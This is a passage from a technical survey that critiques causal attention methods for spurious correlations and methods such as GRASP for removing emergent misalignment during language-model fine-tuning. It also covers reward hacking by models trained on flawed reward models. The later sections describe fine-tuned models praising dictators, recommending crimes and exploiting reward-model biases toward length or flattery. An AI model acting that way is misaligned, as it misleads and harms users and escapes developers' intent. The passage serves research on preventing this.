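BMCL combines several partitions into a more balanced one and replaces the separate split classifiers with a single classifier that has to adapt quickly to each split. On the small subset, balancing alone raised CaaM's accuracy by 1.0 point, the single classifier alone by 3.1, and both together by 5.6. BMCL also trains with Mixup, which on its own gained 3.1 points over ResNet-18, so BMCL's lead over CaaM doesn't come only from a better partition. BMCL's results also include no measure of variation across runs.

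Directly assuming that the foreground is causal worked at least as well as CaaM's repeated partitioning in the original NICO setting. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (Wen, Qian and colleagues, 2022) cropped each image using an existing saliency detector, which finds the most prominent object. A ResNet-18 trained and tested only on the crops reached 47.54%, compared with the 46.62% published for CaaM. The full method, PrimeNet, makes a rough prediction from the crop and passes it to a network that processes the whole image. It reached 49.00%, but only 43.92% when the rough prediction also came from the whole image. Wen and colleagues copied CaaM's score instead of running it again, so small differences mean little. Users can check the assumption about the foreground by looking at the crops.

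CaaM's reported accuracy within the training distribution is 70.00%, compared with 66.11% for ResNet-18. All the figures in that column of the table are multiples of 1/180, so they may come from a test on 180 images, in which case the difference is only seven images.

All these scores are low for NICO. *Multi-layer Representation Learning for Robust OOD Image Classification* (2022) reports 78% to 80% for a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and tested on NICO contexts absent from its training data, though it used a different selection of images. In *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025), models based on CLIP exceed 90% on most NICO classes. Wang and colleagues mention pretrained weights only for the transformer's heatmaps, so their NICO networks probably started from random weights. This would handicap the transformer in particular, because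 Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022) found in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?* that transformers are more robust than convolutional networks when pretrained on enough data. A gain from 42% to 47% for a network trained from scratch is weak evidence about whether CaaM would improve a pretrained one.

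## Other attention designs and what their causal claims rest on

CaaM tries to remove confounding by dividing the training images into splits. *Front-door adjustment* uses a mediator instead, so it doesn't require observing the confounder or approximating it with a partition. *Causal Attention for Vision-Language Tasks* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) builds an attention module on this idea for networks that describe images or answer questions about them. In the paper's example, so many training captions read "person riding horse" that a network learns to write "riding" whenever it detects a person and a horse, even if the person is driving a carriage.

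### The front-door formula

Let X be the input, Z the mediator, Y the outcome and C an unobserved confounder of X and Y. The front-door formula is

$$P(Y\mid do(X))=\sum_z P(z\mid X)\,\sum_{x'}P(x')\,P(Y\mid z,x')$$

The outer sum covers the effect of the input on the mediator. The inner sum covers the effect of the mediator on the outcome. It is a back-door adjustment in which X itself blocks the path Z ← X ← C → Y, so x′ ranges over all inputs and not just the current one. The formula is valid under three conditions:

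- Every causal path from X to Y passes through Z.
- No back-door path from X to Z is open.
- X blocks every back-door path from Z to Y.

Each value of the mediator must also occur with each value of the input, or the data do not determine P(Y | z, x′).

The textbook example is smoking (X), tar in the lungs (Z) and cancer (Y), with a gene that may promote both smoking and cancer. In a made-up version, half of the people smoke, and 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have tar in their lungs.

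| | Cancer rate with tar | Cancer rate without tar |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 50% | 40% |
| Non-smokers | 20% | 10% |

49% of smokers and 11% of non-smokers have cancer, a difference of 38 points. But tar raises the rate by only 10 points in each group. Weighting smokers and non-smokers equally gives a rate of 35% with tar and 25% without. Smoking therefore leads to a rate of 0.9 × 35% + 0.1 × 25% = 34%, and not smoking to 26%. The causal effect is 8 points, and the other 30 come from the gene.

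### Attention within and across samples

Yang and colleagues treat attention as a selector that picks evidence Z from the input, followed by a predictor that turns Z into an answer. Evaluating both sums exactly would mean running the network on every combination of evidence and input, so they move the averages inside the network:

$$P(Y\mid do(X))\approx \mathrm{softmax}\big[g(\hat Z,\hat X)\big],\qquad \hat Z=\sum_z P(z\mid h(X))\,z,\qquad \hat X=\sum_x P(x\mid f(X))\,x$$

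Here g is the predictor, and h and f turn the input into queries. *In-sample attention* computes Ẑ using ordinary attention over the current image or sentence. *Cross-sample attention* computes X̂ the same way, but its keys and values come from a dictionary that summarizes the training set. The largest model has one dictionary for images and one for text, each with 500 entries that start as cluster centres of training features. The two attentions share parameters, which keeps Ẑ and X̂ in the same feature space.

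Cross-sample attention is meant to weaken the association between objects that often appear together. If a man's features are combined with those of a bike, a mirror or a brush from other images, and not always with those of a snowboard, the network has to recognise the man from his own features.

Moving the averages inside changes the result. Suppose a yes-or-no answer has a score of 4 with one x′ and −2 with another, and both are equally common. The probabilities are 0.98 and 0.12, which average to 0.55. Averaging the scores first gives a score of 1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.73.

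The weights are a bigger problem because the formula weights each x′ by P(x′), its frequency in the population, whereas cross-sample attention computes its weights from the current input. Suppose the weights in the smoking example favor similar people, so that 70% of the weight goes to smokers when X is a smoker and 70% to non-smokers when X is not. The estimated effect is then 20 points instead of 8. If all the weight goes to similar people, the estimate is 38 points, the confounded difference we started with.

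Even with the correct weights, X̂ would add nothing that the predictor could not learn as a bias term, because it would be the same average vector for every image. Cross-sample attention can contribute something specific to an image only by departing from the formula.

The mediator also fits poorly. Yang and colleagues illustrate confounding with a graph in which common sense ("a person can ride a horse") influences both the image and the set of detected objects. If the evidence Z consists of those objects, the confounder affects the mediator directly, which violates the second condition. The derivation in their supplement uses a different graph, where the confounder affects only X and Y. And since the network selects Z from X, the data never pair one image with evidence from another, so the predictor has to extrapolate to the combinations that the inner sum needs.

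### Results of front-door attention

Even so, the module improved every model Yang and colleagues tried. LXMERT is a model pretrained on images and text, and NLVR2 is a benchmark in which a model judges whether a sentence is true of a pair of photographs.

| Test | Model | Without the module | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning (CIDEr-D score) | LSTM | 125.3 | 128.3 |
| Captioning (CIDEr-D score) | Transformer | 128.5 | 131.7 |
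| Visual questions | LSTM | 65.67% | 67.26% |
| Visual questions | Transformer | 69.82% | 71.27% |
| Visual questions | LXMERT | 72.18% | 73.04% |
| NLVR2 | LXMERT | 74.4% | 76.0% |
| Correct gender words in captions | Transformer | 82% | 92% |
| Correct action words in captions | Transformer | 55% | 64% |

Scores improved most on questions about numbers, by 4.75 points for the LSTM and 2.75 for the Transformer. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign of better attention, because counting requires attending to every relevant object. Pretraining time for LXMERT rose from 816 to 960 GPU hours on the same type of graphics card.

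The gains in gender and action words are the most relevant to spurious correlations, but the test images come from the same collections as the training images, so none of these tests measures what happens when "riding" no longer appears with "horse". The main tables also omit variation across runs.

An ablation separates the effect of the training-set dictionary from that of the extra layers. When the dictionary started as random vectors, the Transformer's captioning score rose 1.3 points to 129.8, compared with a 3.2-point gain for the full method. On visual questions, the random start kept about a quarter of the Transformer's gain and a third of LXMERT's. Starting from real training features therefore accounts for most of the improvement, but a dictionary of typical objects could help a network without removing any confounding.

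Later work kept the same approximation. *Cross-Modal Causal Relational Reasoning for Event-Level Visual Question Answering* (2022) applies it to questions about events in videos, using local features of the current video for the in-sample part and global features for the cross-sample part. In *Vision-and-Language Navigation via Causal Learning* (2024), an agent follows written directions through a building. The method uses back-door adjustment for confounders that the designers can name and front-door attention for the rest. A pooling module condenses each long sequence into global features, and the method then applies front-door attention separately to the agent's views, instructions and route history.

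### Splitting a graph and recombining the parts

Sui, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Attention for Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Classification*, adapted the idea of two complementary attentions to data such as molecules, where atoms are nodes and bonds are edges. Every node and edge receives a causal weight and a trivial weight that sum to 1. The causal weights define one soft subgraph and the trivial weights another, and training combines three losses:

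- The causal part alone has to predict the label.
- The prediction from the trivial part has to be uniform over the classes.
- The causal part, added to the trivial part of a randomly chosen other graph, still has to predict its own label.

The third loss imitates the back-door adjustment, with the trivial part as the confounder. Its weights are closer than those of cross-sample attention to the weights in the adjustment formula, because random pairing draws trivial parts in proportion to how common they are in the data.

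It is less clear why the trivial part should contain the spurious feature. Suppose the attention puts both the causal and the spurious substructure in the "causal" part. The remainder then contains no information about the label, so the second loss is low. Random recombination keeps the two substructures together, so it doesn't raise the third loss. The arrangement even lowers the first loss, because the spurious substructure also helps to predict the training labels.

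The three losses therefore do not exclude a predictive spurious feature by themselves, which agrees with Chen and colleagues' impossibility result for graphs. The method can still help if the network happens to isolate the causal substructure first, and Sui and colleagues reported gains on synthetic graphs with a known spurious part. On a new dataset, a chemist could look at the highlighted substructures to see whether the network has isolated the causal one.

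### Replacing the pooling layer after training

Chew and Wang's *Deep Attention Reweighting* (DAR) addresses a limitation of last-layer retraining (DFR), which can only reweight features that already mix bird and background.

Chew and Wang traced much of this mixing to *global average pooling*, the step in which a convolutional network averages each feature map over all positions. In Dominoes images, which join an object to a handwritten digit, a typical feature map responded to both halves, but individual positions within it mostly responded to only one. If a map has the value 6 at an object position, 2 at a digit position and 0 at two others, its average is 2. Swapping the 6 and the 2 leaves the average unchanged, so no later layer can distinguish the two cases from this map. Weighting the object position by 0.9 and the digit position by 0.1 instead gives 5.6 before the swap and 2.4 after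 it.

The attention module that replaces this average adjusts several learned queries to the current image, then uses them to weight the positions. Chew and Wang freeze the rest of the trained network and fit the module and a new classifier on 1,000 balanced images. They stop at the epoch with the highest minority-group accuracy on 1,000 validation images, so those images need group labels too.

The following table shows accuracy on minority groups, where the spurious correlation does not hold. This accuracy is averaged over all such images, so it is usually higher than worst-group accuracy. The networks were ResNet-18s trained from scratch, and the figures are means over three runs.

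| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | DFR | DAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominoes | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.6% | 79.0% |
| Spawrious (dogs on varied backgrounds) | 89.2% | 95.0% | 94.6% | 98.6% |
| Waterbirds | 67.4% | 76.7% | 73.3% | 74.6% |
| Spuco-Animals | 39.8% | 65.3% | 63.2% | 67.1% |
| CelebA | 90.8% | 95.0% | 96.2% | 97.4% |
| UrbanCars (several spurious cues) | 73.0% | 82.2% | 87.1% | 89.7% |

DAR beats DFR on all six datasets, by 1.2 to 4.0 points. On Waterbirds it trails group DRO and even simple reweighting, which reaches 75.0%. On Colored MNIST, where digit and colour occupy the same pixels, DAR does about as well as DFR, as expected from a method that separates features by position.

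Added capacity doesn't explain DAR's improvement, since retraining the last convolutional layer along with the classifier involves more trainable parameters but helped less. Chew and Wang also trained the same module to predict the digit in Dominoes instead of the object. Swapping the object then accounted for only 6.1% of the total change in the prediction, compared with 95.2% for the normal version. The module can therefore follow either feature equally well, depending on the training labels.

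### A label for every confounder

*MIMM-X* (Fay, Reguigui and colleagues, 2025), a method for medical images, requires much more annotation because users have to name every confounder in advance and label it for every training image. The encoder divides its features into equal blocks, one for the diagnosis and one for each confounder, and a classifier predicts each variable from its own block. A penalty then reduces the *mutual information* (how much one reveals about the other) between the diagnosis block and the confounder blocks.

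The module's "confounder attention" learns one weight per confounder, the same for every image. It does not select regions, so it is not attention in the sense used so far.

Fay and colleagues built training sets in which, for example, 90% of the brain scans in each age group came from one sex and 90% from one of two studies. They tested on data with these correlations inverted and on balanced data. In the third experiment, they induced only the correlation with sex and did not manipulate age or other lung diseases.

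| Task and confounders | Test set | No penalty | Rebalanced data | MIMM-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age from brain scans; sex and study | Inverted | 27.2% | 81.9% | 82.8% |
| | Balanced | 70.2% | 87.3% | 82.6% |
| Fluid around the lungs; sex and age | Inverted | 42.6% | 70.3% | 70.4% |
| | Balanced | 64.0% | 76.4% | 76.5% |
| Fluid around the lungs; sex, age and other diseases | Inverted | 57.4% | 69.4% | 70.2% |
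| | Balanced | 71.5% | 71.4% | 72.9% |

Rebalancing uses the same confounder labels to sample rare combinations more often. It comes within a point of MIMM-X on every inverted test set and beats it by 4.7 points on the balanced brain scans. Fay and colleagues object that rebalancing enlarged the brain-scan training set by 224%, which takes more computation. It is still the simpler method to try first when confounder labels are available.

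The penalty also conflicts with accurate prediction. If two diagnoses are equally common and diagnosis matches sex in 90% of the training images, knowing a patient's sex gives 0.53 bits of information about the diagnosis. A block that encodes diagnosis perfectly and a block that encodes sex perfectly must share at least that much information, so the penalty can reach zero only if one of them becomes less accurate. Independence is the right target for balanced data, but not for the correlated data MIMM-X trains on.

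### Does spectral filtering perform a back-door adjustment?

At the other extreme, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts*, need no confounder labels at all. Their method, Cauvis, trains an object detector on driving scenes in clear daylight for use in fog, rain and darkness. It keeps a pretrained image network frozen and adds *prompts*, learned vectors to which the image features attend. Li and colleagues claim that this cross-attention is equivalent to a back-door adjustment once only its strongest components remain. Their derivation goes as follows:

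1. **Start from the adjustment.** The target is the average of P(Y | X, z) over confounder values z, with weights P(z).
2. **Interpret attention as this average.** Cross-attention updates image feature i by Σⱼ AᵢⱼVⱼ, where Aᵢⱼ is the weight on prompt j and Vⱼ is that prompt's value vector. Li and colleagues read Aᵢⱼ as P(zⱼ | Xᵢ) and Vⱼ as the model's output for Xᵢ under confounder value zⱼ. But Vⱼ is a linear function of the prompt alone, so it can't depend on Xᵢ.
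3. **Replace P(z | X) with P(z).** Without this replacement, the sum in step 2 is the ordinary, confounded prediction P(Y | X). Li and colleagues justify it by assuming that z is independent of X or that the prompts learn to capture P(z). If z is independent of X, there was no confounding to remove. If the prompts capture P(z), the attention weights still depend on the current image.
4. **Keep the strongest components.** A *singular value decomposition* writes the attention matrix as a sum of patterns, A = Σᵢ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, with the singular value σᵢ as the strength of pattern i. Li and colleagues assume that the k strongest patterns are causal and the rest spurious.
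5. **Interpret the removal as an intervention.** Dropping the weak patterns supposedly sets the corresponding confounders to zero, and so yields P(Y | do(X)).

The causal claim rests mainly on the assumption in step 4. Singular values measure strength, and a spurious feature can be strong. If the background contributes a pattern of strength 4 and the bird one of strength 1, keeping only the top component keeps the background and discards the bird. Li and colleagues cite a study in which attention to specific features produced only a few large singular values, but this doesn't show that those few features were causal.

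Step 5 also confuses setting a confounder to one value with averaging over its values. In the earlier example of dry leaves, fixing the context to "ground" gives a bird probability of 0.8, whereas averaging over contexts gives 0.5.

Li and colleagues state that the equality holds only if the learned representation matches the causal subspace, which is close to the conclusion they want to reach. They ablate the prompts, the cross-attention and an additional adapter, but don't compare models with and without the weak singular components.

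Cauvis works well as a detector. Its reported gain of up to 31.4 points in mean average precision, a standard detection score, is over methods that use older image networks. Over a baseline with the same pretrained network and detector, the gain is 5.4 to 7.6 points on the four unseen conditions. With a different detector, Faster R-CNN, it is 0.7 to 2.9 points. Replacing cross-attention with simple addition lowered the score by 2.4 points, so cross-attention helps, whether or not it performs an adjustment.

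### Matching the formula to the network

A formula from causal inference applies to a network only if the network's quantities are the variables in the formula. One can check this by writing down what the network computes for each symbol. For example, the weights used for P(z) must not depend on the current input, and something must ensure that the features used for a confounder describe it.

| Design | In the formula | In the network |
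|---|---|---|
| Front-door attention | P(x′), the frequency of each input | Weights computed from the current input |
| Front-door attention | A mediator that the confounder does not affect directly | Selected image features, with no guarantee of this |
| Causal attention for graphs | The confounder | Whatever the attention leaves in the trivial part |
| Spectral filtering | P(z), the frequency of each confounder value | Weights computed from the current input |
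| Spectral filtering | The effect of X after adjustment | The strongest attention patterns |

Another test is to swap the words "causal" and "spurious" throughout a method's description. If the architecture, losses and data would stay the same, nothing in them distinguishes causal from spurious. DAR passes because the swap would require a different balanced set. Spectral filtering fails because calling the strongest component spurious would not change the computation.

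The objection to the causal names is that they imply more than better accuracy. A causal adjustment removes confounding however the correlation later changes, and front-door adjustment does so even for confounders nobody has thought of. A user who believes that a module performs such an adjustment may skip the search for spurious features. If the module's quantities do not match those in the adjustment formula, the proof gives no reason to expect this protection, and only tests under changed correlations can provide evidence of it.

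Designers can reply that the structure is a useful bias whether or not it is called causal. Mixing in features from other samples discourages a network from relying on fixed combinations, just as data augmentation does, and nobody requires augmentation to satisfy the front-door conditions. Causal reasoning may also have led designers to structures they would not otherwise have tried. The experiments with DAR support this reply particularly well, because a larger module without attention did worse.

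This is a good defence of the modules but not of the equations. A bias is useful only if it suits the dataset, as EIIL's failure on MCOLOR showed. A designer who relies on this defence should therefore compare the module with one of equal size that lacks the supposedly causal step, using test data where the correlation has changed. In the experiments above, front-door attention was neither compared with such a module nor tested on such data. Cauvis was tested in new weather and lighting, which supports its use in those conditions, but the effect of its singular values was not tested separately.

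| Design | Main assumption | Annotation needed | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front-door attention | Selected features act as a valid mediator, and attention over a dictionary approximates the average over inputs | Ordinary task labels | Correct gender words in captions rose from 82% to 92%, on images like the training images |
| Causal attention for graphs | The attention puts the spurious substructure in the trivial part | Class labels | Gains on synthetic graphs with a known spurious part |
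| DAR | Causal and spurious features occupy at least partly different positions | 1,000 group-balanced images, plus group labels for validation | Higher minority-group accuracy than DFR on six out of six datasets |
| MIMM-X | The list of confounders is complete, and independent feature blocks are the right target | A label for every confounder on every training image | 82.8% on inverted brain scans, against 27.2% without the penalty and 81.9% with rebalancing |
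| Cauvis (spectral filtering) | The strongest attention patterns are causal | Object classes and boxes | 5.4 to 7.6 points gained in unseen conditions with the same detector and pretrained network |

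## Removing spurious correlations from language models

Grouping methods need exceptions such as waterbirds on land, and invariant training needs a correlation whose strength varies. The data for fine-tuning a language model may have neither. *Fine-tuning* means training an already capable, *pretrained* model further on a smaller dataset for one task. If that dataset came from a single prompt or forum, every example can have the same unwanted trait, leaving no minority group to upweight and no way to split the data so that the correlation varies. But the pretrained model can be used for comparison because, unlike a classifier trained from scratch, it has already learned from a much wider range of text, in which the task and the trait often occurred separately.

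### Emergent misalignment as a spurious correlation

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 examples of insecure code and found that the models praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about unrelated subjects. They called this *emergent misalignment*. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives the rate of misaligned answers in their study as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared, so the vulnerable code alone doesn't explain it.

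Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, explain this with a confounder, the intent C of whoever produced the data:

$$\text{task } T \;\leftarrow\; \text{intent } C \;\rightarrow\; \text{trait } S$$

On their account, the code looks as though a malicious programmer had hidden the vulnerabilities in it, so every example combines the task of writing vulnerable code with a malicious persona. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues describe the model's answer y to a prompt x as an average over the personas p it might adopt:

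$$P(y \mid x)=\sum_p P(y \mid x,p)\,P(p \mid x)$$

In a pretrained model, the weight P(p | x) of each persona p depends on the prompt x. Fine-tuning raises the weight of the malicious persona for all prompts, including those about history or cooking. Suppose this persona gives a harmful answer half the time and the others never do. If its weight on unrelated questions rises from 0.1% to 8%, the rate of harmful answers rises from 0.05% to 4%.

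A trait that never varies within a dataset cannot correlate with anything else in it. The correlation appears only when the dataset is compared with the pretraining text, where most vulnerable code is presumably accidental.

### Finding the trait in the weight update

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues propose a method called GRASP (gradient projection of associated spurious patterns), which looks for the trait in the changes that fine-tuning makes to the weights. It uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common technique that freezes each pretrained weight matrix W and trains a small correction ΔW. The theory treats ΔW as proportional to the sum of the gradients of the N training examples and divides each gradient into a trait part and a task part. It makes three assumptions:

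1. The trait is coherent. Its part of the gradient is αᵢu_S v_Sᵀ for every example i, so only the strength αᵢ > 0 varies. The vector v_S is the input direction that triggers the trait, and u_S is the output direction that expresses it.
2. The task is complex. Its average gradient μ_T spreads about evenly over r_T directions, one for SQL injection, say, and another for hard-coded passwords. Individual examples deviate from this average by about τ.
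3. The trait is surprising. Its average strength ᾱ_S is much larger than both the size of μ_T and τ/√N, because the pretrained model can already write code but does not expect malice to come with it.

As in the spectral filtering of the previous section, a singular value decomposition writes ΔW as a sum of patterns ordered by strength. Let u₁ and v₁ be the output and input directions of the strongest pattern, and let κ be the strength of the trait divided by the size of the average task gradient. Theorem 1 sets a lower limit on how well the pattern matches the trait:

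$$|u_1\cdot u_S|\times|v_1\cdot v_S| \ge 1-\frac{2}{\kappa\sqrt{r_T}}-\varepsilon$$

The error ε is at most of order τ/(ᾱ_S√N). The left side is 1 when the strongest pattern matches the trait exactly. If the trait is five times as strong as the average task gradient and the task spreads over 16 directions, the bound is 1 − 2/(5 × 4) = 0.9, ignoring the last term. Still over 16 directions, the bound falls to 0.5 if the trait is as strong as the average task gradient, and to zero if it is half as strong, in which case the theorem guarantees nothing. More data shrinks only the last term.

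The largest singular value of ΔW measures its strongest link between an input direction and an output direction. The proof bounds this value from below and above. The link along the trait's directions gives a lower bound of Nᾱ_S minus the most that the task and the noise can cancel. The link along u₁ and v₁ gives an upper bound of Nᾱ_S times the overlap on the left side of the formula, plus the most that the task and the noise can add. Both bounds can hold only if the overlap is large.

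The sum of gradients is a simplification. Training takes hundreds of steps, and the trait's gradient should shrink once the model has learned the trait, but the theory treats the gradient's average strength as constant.

### Projecting the direction out

GRASP has three stages:

1. Fine-tune the model normally with LoRA and save the final ΔW.
2. For each adapted weight matrix, compute u and v, the singular vectors of the strongest pattern in ΔW.
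3. Discard the fine-tuned weights and train again from the pretrained model. At every step, remove from each gradient g its component along uvᵀ:

$$g' = g-(u^\top g\,v)\,uv^\top$$

If u = v = (1, 0), then uᵀgv is the top-left entry of the gradient. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}-3\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

This step can no longer change the link from the first input to the first output, but it can still change the links from the first input to the second output and from the second input to the first output. GRASP therefore blocks only one route per matrix, and the model could still learn the trait through others.

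By Theorem 2, under the same assumptions, the projection removes nearly all of the trait's gradient and at most about 1/√r_T of the average task gradient, which is a quarter if the task spreads over 16 directions. In practice, some of the blocked component can return, because the optimizer AdamW rescales the gradient before each update and LoRA trains two factors of ΔW rather than ΔW itself. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues measured this component, which lies along uvᵀ, after training. On average over 196 weight matrices, it was 0.718 of the size of ΔW after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.015 after GRASP.

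### Deleting a concept or blocking new reliance on it

*Concept ablation fine-tuning* (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes an unwanted concept from a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Someone must first identify the direction that represents the concept. During fine-tuning, CAFT deletes the component along that direction from the *residual stream*, the running vector to which each transformer layer adds its output.

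A small example shows how this differs from GRASP. Suppose that a pretrained weight matrix turns the input (1, 1) into (6, 2):

$$\begin{pmatrix}5&1\\0&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}6\\2\end{pmatrix}$$

Deleting the first direction from the activations leaves (0, 2), even if the pretrained model had good reasons for the 6. GRASP changes the weights instead. A step of size 0.1 along the projected gradient from the earlier example gives

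$$\begin{pmatrix}5&0.9\\-0.1&1.8\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}5.9\\1.7\end{pmatrix}$$

The 5 stays in the matrix, so the model keeps what it had already learned about this direction.

This matters when the concept has a legitimate use. A model may need to represent malicious intent to recognise a phishing email, and erasing that concept could do the kind of damage that Joshi and colleagues found for word overlap. However, GRASP also preserves any bias the pretrained model already had, so it is unsuitable for removing an existing bias.

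### When the strongest direction is the task

Suppose the trait has strength 1, the average task gradient has size 3, and all directions are at right angles. If the task spreads evenly over 16 directions, each has strength 3/4, so the trait is the strongest pattern. (Theorem 1 gives no guarantee here, but its conditions are sufficient, not necessary.) If the task spreads evenly over only 4 directions, each has strength 3/2, and GRASP will block part of the task instead.

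This is likely when the task is narrow and new to the model, such as always answering in a fixed template. It is also likely when the pretrained model already assigns the trait a high probability. For example, if the model already gives casual writing a high probability on a finance forum, a casual tone will produce little gradient.

GRASP thus assumes that the wanted change is complex and the unwanted one is simple, much as LfF and EIIL assume that the spurious feature is easier to learn. Its computation does not depend on which change the user wants. If a company fine-tuned a model to be polite in many kinds of conversation, politeness would be a coherent, surprising pattern, so GRASP would remove it.

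Gilligan-Lee and colleagues recommend inspecting the top singular vectors to judge whether they represent something worth removing, and checking for a gap between the first singular value and the rest. In two of their experiments, the first singular value was on average 2.3 and 2.8 times the second, and the later ones declined smoothly. A gap shows that one pattern dominates, but not whether that pattern is the trait. Comparing the insecure-code update with the update from the educational version would be more informative, since the theory predicts a dominant persona pattern only in the insecure-code update.

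### Results with GRASP

The main experiment used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model and the insecure-code dataset. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues collected 100 answers to each of eight general questions and had language models judge them under two protocols, one that leaves out incoherent answers and one that counts them. The task score is the percentage of vulnerable completions on 1,000 coding prompts. The pretrained model scores 39.9%.

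| Method | Misaligned, coherent answers only | Misaligned, all answers | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 59.1% | 93.9% |
| CAFT, directions from principal components | 0.5% | – | 84.8% |
| CAFT, directions from a sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | – | 87.3% |
| Gradient projection with a labelled direction, 1 epoch | 0.6% | 1.0% | 78.8% |
| The same, 2 epochs | 3.3% | 9.8% | 93.6% |
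| GRASP, 2 epochs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, 3 epochs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.3% |

After three epochs, GRASP keeps 97% of the improvement in the task score over the pretrained model. None of its 800 answers were misaligned, so the true rate on these questions is probably below about 0.4%, though eight questions are a narrow sample. The fall from 59.1% is less impressive than it looks, because most of the answers counted in that figure were not misaligned under the protocol that removes incoherent text. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues name the looser protocol after Betley and colleagues, but Nadaf reports that the original also required a minimum level of coherence.

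The labelled direction is the average difference between activations on misaligned and aligned answers. Projecting it out of the gradient worked for one epoch, but misalignment returned in the second, apparently because the model learned the persona along other directions. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that the strongest pattern cannot have been the task, since blocking it would have destroyed the task score. But the model could have relearned the task along other directions too. The score rose from 86.2% to 92.3% in the third epoch, which is also consistent with GRASP having blocked part of the task and the model having relearned it.

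The other two experiments used a Qwen chat model with 1.5 billion parameters. One dataset contains 7,049 conversations with subtly wrong medical advice. The other contains 3,407 financial posts from Reddit, of which 70% lean right and 30% are neutral, so not every example in this dataset has the trait. The table compares GRASP with deleting the same automatically found direction from the activations, either during or after fine-tuning.

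| Measure | Pretrained | Ordinary fine-tuning | Deletion during training | Deletion after training | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers, medical data | – | 2.7% | 1.3% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Adherence to the medical task (0–5) | – | 2.28 | 2.85 | 1.18 | 2.28 |
| Political score (1 is right, 0 is left) | 0.336 | 0.473 | 0.459 | 0.416 | 0.397 |
| Financial content (0–5) | 1.69 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.99 |

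The medical task is to give bad medical advice without becoming misaligned elsewhere. The share of misaligned answers to the 800 general questions fell from 2.7% to 0.5%, or from roughly 22 answers to 4. Deletion during training gave better adherence than GRASP but left more misalignment. Deletion after training led the model to refuse 65 of the general questions.

On the Reddit data, GRASP reduced political drift, measured against the pretrained model, from 0.137 to 0.061. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues emphasise that the score for financial content also improved, from 0.77 to 0.99. But the pretrained model scored 1.69, so fine-tuning had made the financial answers worse and GRASP recovered about a quarter of the loss. The experiment supports using GRASP to limit political drift, but it can't show that GRASP preserves what a model learns about finance from fine-tuning, because fine-tuning didn't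 improve the financial answers on this measure.

The experiment also used GPT-4o both to sort the training posts by political lean and to judge the lean of the fine-tuned model's answers, so any systematic error in how GPT-4o identifies right-leaning text would affect both steps. None of the three result tables shows variation across training runs.

### Independent evidence on the assumptions

No one appears to have independently replicated GRASP yet. The closest test is Nadaf's study of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Before fine-tuning, Nadaf had the model read the same responses under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful, and derived a small set of persona directions from the differences in activations. Directions found separately in four subject areas overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would, which supports the idea that the persona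 exists before fine-tuning.

Deleting these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while deleting random directions changed nothing. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the training data. This supports the objection that deleting a concept can destroy the model's ability to do the task.

Removing the same directions from the weight gradient had no effect (the rate was 26.6%, compared with 26.7%). Nadaf's procedure differs from GRASP's, so this is not direct evidence against GRASP. Nadaf took the directions from the pretrained model and trained only matrices that write to the residual stream, whereas GRASP takes a separate pair of directions from each matrix's own update and trains seven matrices per layer. The result shows that projecting a relevant direction out of the gradient is not always enough, so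 GRASP's success must depend on which directions it blocks and where.

Nadaf's results also cast doubt on the assumption that the trait dominates the gradient. The first training step on insecure code pushed the model further towards misaligned answers than the first step on the educational version did, but the difference was only about 7% of the effect they shared. A step on harmless chat pushed it further than either. After 375 steps, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned when the model was trained on insecure code, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% when it was trained on educational code. The contrast the causal account relies on was therefore absent in this model, and if anything reversed.

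Other measurements of gradients give mixed results. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) scores each training example by how closely its gradient resembles the gradient of the fine-tuned model's harmful answers. These scores identified the harmful training examples with an accuracy of 0.865 for a Mistral model but only 0.604 for a Qwen coding model, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. A signal that is weak in single examples could still be clear in the sum over thousands, which GRASP uses. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports larger gradients during training on risky financial advice than on safe advice, as expected if the model assigns low probability to harmful data. However, the safe phase came after a risky one, and the size of the whole gradient doesn't show how much of it comes from the persona.

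### Reward models that favour length or flattery

Developers also train language models on human preferences. They first train a *reward model* to score answers, using pairs in which a person preferred one answer to another. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two answers, the usual model of the preference is

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}$$

The developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. Preferred answers are often longer or more agreeable than rejected ones, and a reward model can learn to score these features instead of quality. *Reward hacking* occurs when the language model exploits such errors. A spurious feature is therefore more harmful here than in a classifier, because training pushes the language model toward answers that score well on the feature even if their quality is poor.

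The simplest remedy is to name the spurious feature and penalize the model for relying on it. But developers cannot list every such feature in advance, and some, such as the apologetic refusals that *UNMASK* flagged, are partly legitimate.

### Identifying quality with and without a surrogate

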